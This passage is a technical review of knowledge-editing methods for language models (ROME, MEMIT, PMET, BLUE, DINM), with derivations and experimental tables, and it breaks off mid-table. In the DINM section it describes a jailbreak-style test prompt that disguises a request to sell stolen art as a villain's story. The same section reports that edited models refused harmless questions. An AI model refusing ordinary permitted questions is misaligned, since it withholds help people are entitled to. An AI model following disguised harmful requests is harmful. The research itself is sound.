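Restoring several layers together has a similar effect on the results. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect of restoring a group of layers with the sum of the layers' separate effects. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed peak. When they restored one layer at a time, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak. Meng and colleagues also reported negligible single-layer effects. These findings make tracing better evidence for several layers acting together than for any one of them.

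The apparent importance of the last subject token also depends somewhat on the measure. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects and measured the probability of the answer, the effects at the last subject token added up to 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens. The ratio was only 1.22 when they measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the old and new subjects' answers.

Later traces on other models have mostly found the same general region. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports early activity at the tokens that name the subject, and later activity at the end of the prompt, in every language model it covers. But LLaVA-type models, which add image input to an existing language model, showed only the late activity. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the early site in LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead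 of writing strictly from left to right. Feed-forward layers again contributed most. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring only the early feed-forward layers in LLaDA had an effect of 0.917, compared with 0.207 for the late ones. Restoring only attention never had an effect above 0.389.

The evidence for the Qwen family is less clear. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found the strongest effects in early feed-forward layers for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA, but in early attention layers for models based on Qwen. The difference persisted in a test of 100 prompts with single-token subjects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also reports an early contribution from attention in Qwen, but describes it as secondary to the feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues had already found that attention in the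 first layers was more prominent in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2, and suggested that attention weights might store more of the information in those models.

Mixture-of-experts models raise a further problem, because they split each feed-forward layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) selected the best layer on one set of facts and checked it on another. In a Qwen3 model, layer 44 was best on both sets. In Mixtral, layer 19 was best on the first set, but layer 21 did slightly better on the second, with an effect of 0.496 against 0.457. The paper therefore treats layer 19 as part of a broader band.

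Within the chosen layer, one expert in Qwen3 had a larger effect than comparable experts, while in Mixtral the effect came from the whole set of experts that the token passed through. A fact in Mixtral may therefore depend on several output matrices even within one layer.

### Finding the key and the target vector

Once Meng and colleagues have chosen a layer, a ROME edit has three steps and takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL. Suppose we want the model to output "Paris" as the location of the Space Needle.

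The first step is to find the key. The neuron activations at the end of "The Space Needle" depend partly on the words before it, so ROME puts several random pieces of text in front of the name and averages the results:

k = (1/N) · [k(x₁ + subject) + k(x₂ + subject) + … + k(x_N + subject)]

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the random prefixes. The paper's main text gives 50 of them, while the implementation appendix describes 20, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Leaving out the prefixes lowered the overall CounterFact score from 89.2 to 86.1, but using more or longer ones made almost no difference.

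This key contains the subject but no relation, because the text ends with the subject's name. The layer therefore returns the new value whenever the model reads "The Space Needle", even if the question is about the tower's height or architect. This helps explain why ROME disturbed other facts about the edited subject much more than FiNE did.

The second step searches for a value that changes the location and as little else as possible. ROME replaces the layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector *z*, runs the rest of the model, and uses gradient descent to reduce this loss:

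L(z) = −average log P("Paris" | prefix + prompt, with z) + λ · KL

The first part shrinks as "Paris" becomes more likely. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. ROME calculates it for the prompt "The Space Needle is a", between the model's original predictions and its predictions with *z* in place. If *z* made the model continue with "French restaurant" instead of "tower", the penalty would rise. The search stops after 20 steps or when the loss falls to 0.05, and the resulting *z* becomes the target vector *v*. The model's weights have not yet changed.

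The penalty uses only one short prompt, so the edited model can still describe the subject as a different kind of thing. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used Sonic Drift 2 for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift. The larger GPT-J seemed to preserve the nature of the subject better.

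### Writing the pair into the matrix

The last step changes W so that it returns *v* for *k*. Many matrices would do this, and ROME looks for the one that disturbs the existing memory least. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already handles, and the columns of V the values that belong to them. The new matrix Ŵ should

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v

where the double bars mean the sum of the squares of all entries. Meng and colleagues assume that the old matrix W was already the best fit before they added the new fact. For a least-squares fit, that means

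WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

To include the new condition, they add a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and look for the point where the derivative of

½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk − v)

with respect to Ŵ is zero. This gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the equation for the old matrix removes V. With C = KKᵀ, what remains is

(Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ

and multiplying by the inverse of C gives the update:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk = v then determines Λ:

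Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The numerator is the difference between what the layer should return and what it returns now. V no longer appears in the formula, so the update can be computed without knowing which values the layer already stores. The update is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives ROME its name. The update can change every weight in W.

The matrix C describes which keys the layer usually receives. Meng and colleagues estimate it by running Wikipedia articles through the model and collecting 100,000 keys from all kinds of tokens, not only names. A direction that appears often and strongly in these keys gets a large entry in C. The formula uses the inverse of C, so it keeps the change small in such directions and allows a larger change in rare ones.

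We can show this with a layer of two neurons and two outputs. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let C be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, so that the direction (1, 0) carries four times as much weight in ordinary text as (0, 1). We want the key (1, 1) to return (3, 1).

The layer currently returns (1, 1), so the missing part is (2, 0). Dividing each entry of the key by the matching entry of C gives C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), and the denominator is 1 × 0.25 + 1 × 1 = 1.25, so Λ = (2, 0) / 1.25 = (1.6, 0). Multiplying this column by the row (0.25, 1) gives an update with (0.4, 1.6) in its first row and (0, 0) in its second. Adding the update to the identity matrix produces the results in the third column of this table. The last column shows the results if we ignore C and treat both directions as equally common.

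| Key | Output before | Output after the ROME update | Output if the update ignores C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (1, 0), the common direction | (1, 0) | (1.4, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1), the rare direction | (0, 1) | (1.6, 1) | (1, 1) |

Both updates write the new pair exactly. ROME moves the output for the common direction by 0.4 and the output for the rare one by 1.6, while the simpler update moves each by 1. If we weight the squared changes by how common the directions are, the total is 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2 for ROME and 4 × 1² + 1² = 5 for the simpler update.

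The same formula also gives the side effect on any other key *x*. Its output moves by

Λ · (kᵀC⁻¹x)

In the example, the key (4, −1) gives 0.25 × 4 − 1 = 0, so its output stays the same. The output for a key very similar to the edited one changes almost as much as the output for the edited key. So if the model represents two Seattle landmarks with similar keys, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris will tend to move the other landmark there too. CounterFact tests for this with its neighbouring subjects. C reduces the average disturbance across ordinary text, but it gives no special protection to a rarely mentioned neighbour.

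### Trying other layers and tokens

ROME can edit any layer and take the key from any token, which allowed Meng and colleagues to test their account of recall. They repeated the edits in GPT-2 XL at every combination of layer and token position and measured generalization and specificity. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, where both measures peaked in the middle layers and generalization was highest at layer 18. At earlier or later tokens, the edits failed to carry over to rewordings, changed other facts, or both.

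These are the same token and nearly the same layers that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took the agreement as confirmation that middle feed-forward layers store the facts.

They also fine-tuned the attention weights at layer 33, near the centre of attention's effect in the traces, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, limiting how far each weight could change. The edited model completed the original prompt with Rome but still described the tower as a symbol of France when asked another question. After the ROME edit, the model called it the symbol of Rome and placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica. This fits the idea that late attention passes on an answer that earlier layers have retrieved.

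The sweep is good evidence that the location of a ROME edit matters. It only measures where a new fact can be written, so it does not directly show where the model stored the old one. It also compares only averages, whereas Peter Hase and colleagues later challenged the inference by comparing tracing and editing fact by fact.

The account seems to apply beyond GPT. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that ROME also works on Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

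### What ROME leaves open

Meng and colleagues meant ROME mainly as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. It edits one fact at a time, and repeated edits to the same model can eventually make it collapse. Each edit also works in only one direction. After ROME changes the fact "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the model may still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, because the key for "Seattle" is different. Changing both answers takes two edits. The survey describes a later method, BIRD, that adds the reverse relation to ROME's objective.

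Meng and colleagues experimented on facts about named things and did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. Other kinds of knowledge may need a different choice of token. According to the survey, the MEMIT-CSK paper argued that common-sense knowledge depends on the verb and object as well as the subject, and therefore tested corrupting and editing at all three.

A successful edit can also lead the model to invent details. After Meng and colleagues changed the musician Garth Knox's birthplace to Frankfurt, GPT-2 XL gave Knox a degree from the University of Frankfurt and a doctorate from Tübingen. Fifteen volunteers also compared text from ROME with text from constrained fine-tuning across 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. This loss of fluency had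 not shown up in the automatic fluency score.

### One layer for unsafe answers

ROME needs a subject whose last token supplies the key. A request designed to get dangerous advice out of a model often has no such subject, and many different answers can be harmful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the survey's, developed Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring (DINM) for this case in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*. Like ROME, DINM edits the output matrix of a single layer, but it chooses the layer and calculates the change differently.

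DINM starts with one harmful request, one safe answer and one unsafe answer. In an example from SafeEdit, the test set that Wang and colleagues built, the request asks where to sell stolen art and hides the question in a story about a villain explaining a plan. The safe answer refuses and explains why. DINM runs both answers through the model and measures how far apart their hidden states are at each layer:

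chosen layer = the layer *l* with the largest ‖h_safe(l) − h_unsafe(l)‖

Wang and colleagues call this the toxic layer. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, it was layer 29 for 1,147 of the 1,350 test cases, layer 30 for 182 and layer 32 for the other 21. In Mistral-7B, it was the last layer in every case.

This procedure never tests whether the chosen layer causes the unsafe answer. Hidden states tend to grow as layers add to them, so the hidden states for two different answers may be furthest apart near the end of the model whether or not one answer is toxic. Comparing two harmless answers would help separate these explanations.

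For the edit, DINM freezes all the other weights and fine-tunes the chosen output matrix for ten steps. It uses no key, target vector or closed formula. The loss has two parts:

L = 0.1 · L_edit + L_keep

L_edit is the negative log-probability of the safe answer to the harmful request, so it falls as the refusal becomes more likely. L_keep is a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on an ordinary question close to the original ones. DINM also appends a sentence to every request, asking for a correct answer if the request is reasonable.

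Wang and colleagues then tested whether an edit based on one request carried over to others. They tried the harmful question without its disguise, the same question in a different disguise, a different question in the original disguise, and requests where both were new. On average, the share of safe answers to these variations rose from 43.51% to 86.74% in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and from 47.30% to 96.84% in Mistral-7B.

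The added sentence is responsible for a good part of this. The following table gives the average share of safe answers, in percent, across the edited request and the four kinds of variation:

| Version | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Added sentence, no editing | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| Editing, no added sentence | 81.7 | 80.3 |
| Sentence and editing, random layer | 80.3 | 67.9 |
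| Full DINM | 88.6 | 96.6 |

The sentence alone gives about half of the full improvement in both models, and editing alone gives more. The choice of layer seems to matter much more in Mistral than in LLaMA, but the main comparison uses the weakest of three alternatives for Mistral. Its "random layer" figure is identical to the result for layer 1 in a more detailed comparison, where layer 15 reached 76.7% and layer 31 reached 77.6%. The last layer still does much better than the one directly below it.

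Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases toxicity from the weights, while conventional safety training leaves those weights unchanged and shifts activations away from them. They trained a classifier to recognize toxic text and measured how closely the columns of the output matrix resembled the classifier's toxic direction. DINM reduced this resemblance by 2.72% and did not change the activations entering the matrix, whereas conventional training shifted those activations considerably.

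The zero shift is a weak argument for erasure because DINM edits only that layer's output matrix, and changing this matrix cannot affect its input when the model reads the same text. Wang and colleagues describe the mechanism as hypothetical.

The edits had side effects as well. Mistral's score on a general knowledge test fell from 51.24 to 47.53, and the edited models sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court. They also tended to repeat themselves. For example, after refusing to help sell stolen art, Mistral wrote the same sentence about the law several times.

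Repetition is a serious problem for the reported success rates, because a model that answers "Car. Car. Car." passes a safety classifier without having learned to refuse. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, applied DINM to six models and counted repetitive answers separately. With 50 harmful requests, unsafe answers almost disappeared, but almost all the answers from Llama-3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B were repetitive. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

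That test used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every model. The rate matches the original setting for LLaMA-2 but is 50 times the original for Mistral, so it was probably too high for Mistral. Dong and colleagues also tried smaller values on Mistral, including the original one. Repetition fell, but more answers were unsafe, and additional training steps stopped helping before the model became reliably safe.

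They then made ten edits in a row, each based on a different harmful request, and tested the model on all ten requests after every edit. Failures, which included unsafe and repetitive answers, fell steadily only in Llama-2-7B. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits.

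## The view that many facts should be written over several layers at once

ROME writes one fact into one layer, although the traces suggest that several layers act together when a model recalls a fact. Its successor MEMIT writes a batch of facts in one calculation and spreads the change over several layers. Batching edits and spreading them over layers are independent choices. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, point out that a researcher can also run MEMIT on a single layer or spread a ROME edit over several.

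### Choosing a range of layers

Meng and colleagues chose the layers for GPT-J by tracing 501 facts the model already predicted correctly. As with GPT-2 XL, they compared the effect of restoring a hidden state with and without keeping the feed-forward outputs corrupted. The difference was largest for layers 3 to 8 and shrank after that. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead changed little, as it had in GPT-2 XL.

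ROME edits a single layer, but "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" treats a whole range of layers as critical. For GPT-NeoX, the range is layers 6 to 10.

MEMIT edits all of layers 3 to 8 because the hidden state is a running sum, so a vector that layer 3 adds is still part of it at layer 8. Each of the six layers can therefore contribute a sixth of a change that ROME would make in one. Splitting the change this way keeps the weight changes small, which earlier research had linked to more robust edits. If we split a change of length 1 into six equal parts, their squared lengths add up to only 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6. But layers 4 to 8 also react to what layer 3 adds, and the later dispute over MEMIT is largely about this reaction.

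In tests on GPT-J, editing more of the critical layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity. Editing late feed-forward layers, which had little effect in the traces, worked considerably worse, and so did editing attention.

### Writing a batch into one matrix

ROME requires the edited key to return its new value exactly. MEMIT drops this condition and treats the new facts as extra data in a least-squares fit. Let K₀ and V₀ contain the keys and values that a layer already stores, and let K and V contain the new ones, with one column per fact. The new matrix Ŵ should minimize

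‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK − V‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the normal equations for this problem:

Ŵ(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + VKᵀ

Now write Ŵ as W + Δ, where Δ is the change we are looking for. As in ROME, Meng and colleagues assume that the old matrix was already the best fit for the old pairs, so WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. Subtracting this removes V₀ and leaves

Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = VKᵀ − WKKᵀ = (V − WK)Kᵀ

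With R = V − WK and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ, the update is

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of R is the difference between the layer's target output for one fact and its current output. Multiplying by Kᵀ pairs each difference with its key. The inverse then reduces the change in directions where the old keys, or the other new keys, have large components. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 entries and a value has 1,600, so for 1,000 facts K is a 6,400 × 1,000 matrix and R is 1,600 × 1,000. The matrix to invert is 6,400 × 6,400 regardless of the number of facts.

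Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ from ordinary text, as they did for ROME, but now give it a weight λ:

C₀ = λ · (average of kkᵀ over sampled keys)

K₀K₀ᵀ is a sum over all the old keys, so λ works like the number of old keys weighed against the new facts. It was set to 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for GPT-NeoX. In GPT-J, raising λ improved specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and generalization. The overall score was highest when λ was around 10,000.

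We can see the effect in the two-neuron layer from the ROME example. W is the identity matrix, C₀ has the entries 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and we want the key (1, 1) to return (3, 1). The gap is (2, 0), and

C₀ + kkᵀ = [5 1; 1 2]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying kᵀ by the inverse of this matrix gives (1/9, 4/9), so the update has (2/9, 8/9) in its first row and (0, 0) in its second. The edited key now returns about (2.11, 1), which is only five ninths of the way to the target. The old keys pull against the new one, and the least-squares fit settles on a compromise.

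For a single fact, this update is simply the ROME update multiplied by five ninths. The side effects shrink in the same proportion. The common direction (1, 0) now returns (1.22, 0), compared with (1.4, 0) after the ROME update, and the rare direction (0, 1) returns (0.89, 1) instead of (1.6, 1). In general, the fraction is

s / (1 + s), where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

In the example, s is 1.25. Doubling λ would halve s, and the key would move 38% of the way to the target. Halving λ would double s, and the key would move 71% of the way.

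These fractions are realistic. If we leave λ out of C₀, the average of kᵀC₀⁻¹k over ordinary keys equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. Dividing by 15,000 gives an *s* of about 1.1, so a typical key would move just over half the way. The key for an unusual name would probably move further.

An edit can succeed even if the layer's output falls short of the target vector, since the new answer may become the most probable one before the output reaches the target. When Gupta and colleagues edited one fact at a time in a single layer, both ROME and MEMIT made the new answer GPT-J's top prediction in 99.8% of cases. The methods differed more in Llama-2, where MEMIT made the new answer more probable than the old one for 91.7% of reworded prompts, compared with 96.7% for ROME.

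### Two facts with the same key

A batch can also contain facts that compete with each other. MEMIT excludes direct contradictions, such as two sports for Michael Jordan, but it allows several facts about one person. These facts share a key because, as in ROME, the key comes from the subject's name without the relation.

Suppose a batch includes two facts about John Smith, that he plays basketball and that he comes from England. The search finds a different target for each fact, v₁ and v₂, but both facts share the key k, and a matrix can return only one vector for a given key. The sum ‖Ŵk − v₁‖² + ‖Ŵk − v₂‖² is smallest when Ŵk is halfway between the targets, and this average may not produce either answer.

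Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, tested this with two sets of 100 facts. Every fact in one set was about John Smith. The other set had the same relations and objects, but a different subject for each fact. MEMIT's success rate hardly changed as the batch grew when the subjects differed, but for the John Smith facts it dropped sharply at a batch size of two and was below 50% at ten.

Their remedy is to search for one target vector that produces the right answer to each prompt about a subject. In batches of 100 facts about John Smith, this raised the success rate from 38% to 71% in Llama-3-8B and from 27% to 51% in GPT-J. MEMIT reached 99% and 100% in these models when every fact had its own subject, so one vector can evidently carry several facts but not as many as 100.

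### Sharing the change among the layers

The full algorithm uses the batch update once in each critical layer. In GPT-J, it works as follows:

1. For each fact, gradient descent searches for a hidden state *z* at layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. ROME's target replaces the output of one feed-forward layer, but this one replaces the entire running sum at the last token of the subject. MEMIT finds all the targets before it changes any weights.
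2. Starting at layer 3, MEMIT collects the keys for that layer and measures how far the hidden state at layer 8 is from *z* for each fact.
3. It divides each gap by the number of layers still to edit, uses the results as the columns of R, and updates the layer's output matrix.
4. It runs the prompts through the changed model, measures the keys and gaps again, and moves on to the next layer.

If *L* is the last critical layer, each fact's share at layer *l* is thus

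r(l) = (z − h(L)) / (L − l + 1)

*MetaKE* (2026) gives a slightly more general version that divides by the number of layers left to edit, so it also works when these layers are not adjacent.

With three layers, the first gets a third of the gap, the second gets half of what remains, and the third gets the rest. If every layer wrote its share exactly, each would contribute a third of the total. The last column shows the result if each layer achieves only five ninths of its share, as in the two-neuron example.

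| Layer | Share of the remaining gap | Gap left with exact updates | Gap left with soft updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 67% | 81% |
| Second | 1/2 | 33% | 59% |
| Third | All | 0% | 26% |

Three layers together close more of the gap than a single soft update, which would leave 44% of it, even though each layer falls short. Because the rule passes every shortfall on to the later layers, the third layer closes 33 percentage points of the gap in this example, compared with 19 for the first.

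For 10,000 facts in GPT-J, updating the weights took 0.90 hours, while finding the target vectors took 6.54 hours. Meng and colleagues ran these searches one after another, but they could have run many in parallel because the searches are independent. ROME, which has to make its edits in sequence, took 12.29 hours.

Meng and colleagues also tried MEMIT on true facts that GPT-J was missing. After they added the results of the US elections of November 2022, the model gave the right answer to every edited prompt and to 94% of the rewordings. In another test, they added the constellations of 289 stars, and GPT-J's accuracy rose from 53% to 86%.

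The benefit of using several layers depends on batch size. Gupta and colleagues found that a single-layer version of MEMIT worked well with up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. With larger batches, spreading the edit over several layers gave better results. In Llama-2-7B, the single-layer version worked well only up to 256 facts, but using more layers did not help with larger batches. They also derived EMMET, a batch version of ROME that keeps ROME's exact condition for every fact.

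An editor can also repeat the procedure to close the gap. In the two-neuron example, a second soft update would remove five ninths of the remaining four ninths, leaving 20% of the gap. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025) tried this with batches of 1,000 CounterFact edits in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*. In GPT-2 XL, one round of MEMIT made the new answer the top prediction for 79% of the facts, and four rounds did so for 99.67%, but the share of neighbouring facts that the model answered correctly fell from 75% to 68.67%. Llama-2-7B collapsed in the second round, and its success rate fell from 91.67% to 14.33%. The method in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) repeats the procedure only for facts whose hidden states are still too far from their targets.

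### PMET: a narrower target and larger early shares

MEMIT's target is a complete hidden state, which includes contributions from attention and earlier layers, but MEMIT makes the feed-forward layers produce the whole change. In *PMET*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that this makes the update imprecise. They first tried searching for a new feed-forward output alone, but sometimes found none that produced the new answer.

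PMET adds one adjustable vector to the attention output and another to the feed-forward output of the last critical layer, and optimizes both together. It then discards the attention vector and writes the feed-forward vector into the weights.

To justify leaving attention unchanged, Li and colleagues ran 1,209 factual statements through GPT-J. They compared the hidden state entering each layer with the outputs of attention and the feed-forward layer, both directly and by converting them into lists of likely words. After layer 15, the feed-forward results gradually settled, but the attention results kept changing. They conclude that attention mainly contains general patterns for extracting knowledge, which a new fact does not alter. This evidence is rather indirect, because how much a component's output changes from layer to layer does not show what its weights store.

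PMET's second change is to divide the gap by the square root of the number of layers left:

r(l) = gap / √(L − l + 1)

With three layers and exact updates, the layers would contribute 58%, 30% and 12% of the change under Li and colleagues' rule, compared with a third each under MEMIT's. Li and colleagues chose the uneven split because they thought an even one lost too much of the information in the target.

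Their ablations with 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J show which change matters more:

| Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PMET | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 | 86.2 |
| Optimizing only the feed-forward output | 98.9 | 89.0 | 71.6 | 85.0 |
| Also changing the attention weights | 99.5 | 93.5 | 68.6 | 84.9 |
| Even spread | 96.7 | 78.4 | 77.3 | 83.3 |

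The square-root rule raises generalization by 14.4 points and lowers specificity by 5.9 points. Optimizing attention as well has a smaller effect, and with 1,000 edits it lowered generalization from 96.6 to 96.1.

The last row fits poorly with the argument about precision. MEMIT, which also spreads its change evenly, scored 85.8 on this test, so PMET's targets did worse than MEMIT's under an even spread. This may be because PMET discards the attention vector, so even a perfectly written feed-forward target delivers only part of the change that the search found. The larger early shares may make up for the missing part. Li and colleagues also found that the weight changes were considerably smaller with the even spread, which fits this explanation.

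### BLUE: editing only the first and last critical layers

Several members of the PMET team later argued against dividing one change among the layers at all. In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the share MEMIT assigns to each layer with the vector gradient descent finds for that layer separately. They tested Llama-3-8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL on 200 CounterFact edits.

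In one experiment, they left the weights unchanged, added a vector directly to the output of one feed-forward layer, and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose. The separately computed vectors raised it by close to 1.0 at every critical layer. With MEMIT's shares, the increase was close to 1.0 only at the last layer. It was below 0.7 at the other layers, and below 0.1 at the first layer in all three models.

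Part of this difference follows from the setup. In Llama-3, MEMIT assigns only a fifth of the gap to the first of the five layers and leaves the rest to the other four. A fifth of a change could have little effect on its own and still be useful in combination. The same objection applies to a second experiment, in which Li and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that the separately computed vectors had more than three times the efficacy on average.

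They also derive an upper limit on the error in the weight update for layer *l*:

error ≤ (‖R* − R_L‖ + (L − l) · ‖R_L‖) · ‖Q‖

Here R* contains the ideal changes for that layer, R_L contains the gaps at the last layer, and Q is the rest of the update formula, Kᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹. Li and colleagues conclude that the error grows with the distance from the last layer. The growing difference they measured between R* and R_L supports this. The factor L − l is weaker evidence, because it enters only in the final step of the proof, where it replaces the smaller factor (L − l)/(L − l + 1), which is always less than 1. The result is still a valid upper limit, but the growth due to this replacement need not occur in the actual error.

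The most direct argument for editing fewer layers comes from another experiment. Li and colleagues updated the critical layers in ascending order and ran a new search at each one, stopping when the loss fell below 0.05. The average number of search steps fell very quickly:

| Model | Steps at each critical layer, from first to last |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 16.37, 8.43, 1.71, 0.32, 0.10 |
| GPT-J | 10.47, 1.68, 0.11, 0, 0, 0 |
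| Llama-3-8B | 25.0, 11.10, 0.63, 0, 0 |

After two updates, there was almost nothing left to correct. Boundary Layer UpdatE (BLUE) therefore edits only two layers and runs a separate search for each. It uses the first critical layer, where MEMIT's share comes from furthest away, and the last, where MEMIT already computes its target. Although the experiment shows that the first two layers are enough, the first and last worked best in a comparison on Llama-3.

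Li and colleagues added BLUE to MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other methods, and made 2,000 edits in consecutive batches of 100. On CounterFact with Llama-3, MEMIT's efficacy rose from 65.65% to 99.57%, its generalization from 64.65% to 94.13% and its specificity from 51.56% to 83.77%. They report an average improvement of 35.59% across the methods and models, but the median of the 12 results is only about 13%, because a few very large gains raise the average. MEMIT improved by 129.61% on Llama-3 but by 6.73% on GPT-J, and AlphaEdit improved by at most 4% on any model.

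Those gains reflect both better targets and how damage builds up over 20 batches. A single batch of 10,000 CounterFact edits gives a more direct comparison of the spreading rules. In Llama-3, BLUE raised MEMIT's generalization from 74.12% to 93.83% but lowered its specificity from 84.18% to 79.34%. In GPT-J, generalization rose from 87.14% to 97.40% and specificity fell from 74.05% to 64.92%. Reducing λ would also improve generalization and lower specificity. Li and colleagues kept MEMIT's other settings the same, so we don't know how much of BLUE's advantage would remain against MEMIT with a lower λ.

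BLUE had the opposite effect on PMET in the same test on Llama-3. Generalization fell from 86.22% to 81.52%, while specificity rose from 77.72% to 84.63%. Li and colleagues suggest that PMET's square-root rule already preserves more of the change, and that two feed-forward layers may be too few to make up for the discarded attention vector.

### What happens to a change on its way up

The objection to BLUE's first experiment doesn't settle whether MEMIT's shares add up as intended. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* by measuring each layer's change when it reached the last critical layer.

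MEMIT calculates the gap at layer 8 and gives layer 4 a vector that points in the same direction. But layers 5 to 8 process that vector before it gets to layer 8, and they may turn or stretch it. For small changes, a matrix J describes their combined effect:

change at layer 8 ≈ J · (change at layer 4)

The direction stays exactly the same only if the change is an eigenvector of J, a vector that J lengthens or shortens without turning. There is no particular reason to expect this. MEMIT can still make progress as long as the vector that arrives points roughly towards the target, meaning the cosine of the angle between the two is above zero.

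Liu and colleagues measured these cosines in Llama-3-8B for 2,000 CounterFact edits. They also recorded the gap remaining at layer 8 after each update, as a fraction of the original gap. The third row of the table is our estimate of that fraction if every layer's update closed 45% of its share of the gap and the resulting changes kept their direction on the way to layer 8. We took the 45% from editing layer 8 alone, which left 0.55 of the gap.

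| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the intended direction | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Gap left by MEMIT | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Gap left if nothing turned | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Gap left if each layer gets the whole remaining gap | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Editing the early layers helps, since MEMIT leaves a smaller gap than editing layer 8 alone. But layers 4 and 5 together close only 9% of the gap. The soft updates explain part of this shortfall, and the change in the step's direction explains more. At layer 4, the cosine between the step and the gap is 0.34, so even a step of the best possible length would leave √(1 − 0.34²) = 94% of the gap. MEMIT could therefore gain little by choosing a different share for that layer.

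A larger step can move the hidden state further from the target. This happened at layer 4 when Liu and colleagues computed each layer's update to close the whole remaining gap. The updates at later layers more than made up for it, and the final gap was smaller than MEMIT's.

Editing facts in a batch adds another source of error. *DOW-KE* (2026) notes that sharing a change evenly across layers requires each layer to write its part exactly and the added vectors to reach the last layer without interference from the other edits in the batch. It found that editing more layers reduced the final gap but did not eliminate it.

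Measuring each layer's effect separately can also be misleading. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad, without costing it accuracy* (2026) took the changes MEMIT had made to five layers and applied them to the original model in different combinations. All five together reduced a dispersion measure to 0.62 of its original value, while any one alone left it between 0.97 and 1.03. The separate effects added up to a reduction of roughly 0.03, compared with 0.38 for the full edit.

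Liu and colleagues agree with the BLUE paper that MEMIT's early targets are poor, but they object to its solution because many different hidden states can produce the same answer, so two separate searches may find incompatible targets. BLUE also leaves the middle layers unused and doubles the number of searches. Li and colleagues report that BLUE usually takes less time than the original methods, but they timed edits one at a time, when updating fewer layers can save a lot of work. In a large batch, the searches take up most of the time. MEMIT took 6.54 hours to find 10,000 targets.

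Their alternative, forward replay, needs only one search for each fact. It searches for a target at layer 4, then runs the model forward with that target in place. The resulting hidden states at layers 5 to 8 become the targets for those layers. These targets are consistent with one another because they all come from the same run. The rest of MEMIT stays the same.

With this method, the remaining gap was 0.37 after layer 4, then 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and finally 0.03. These figures are not directly comparable with MEMIT's, because the two methods aim for different hidden states at layer 8. The edited models' answers allow a fairer comparison. Liu and colleagues wrote 2,000 CounterFact edits into Llama-3 in a single batch and let the model generate its answers freely. The last column gives the percentage of cases in which the model's top prediction on other prompts stayed the same:

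| Method | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Other predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
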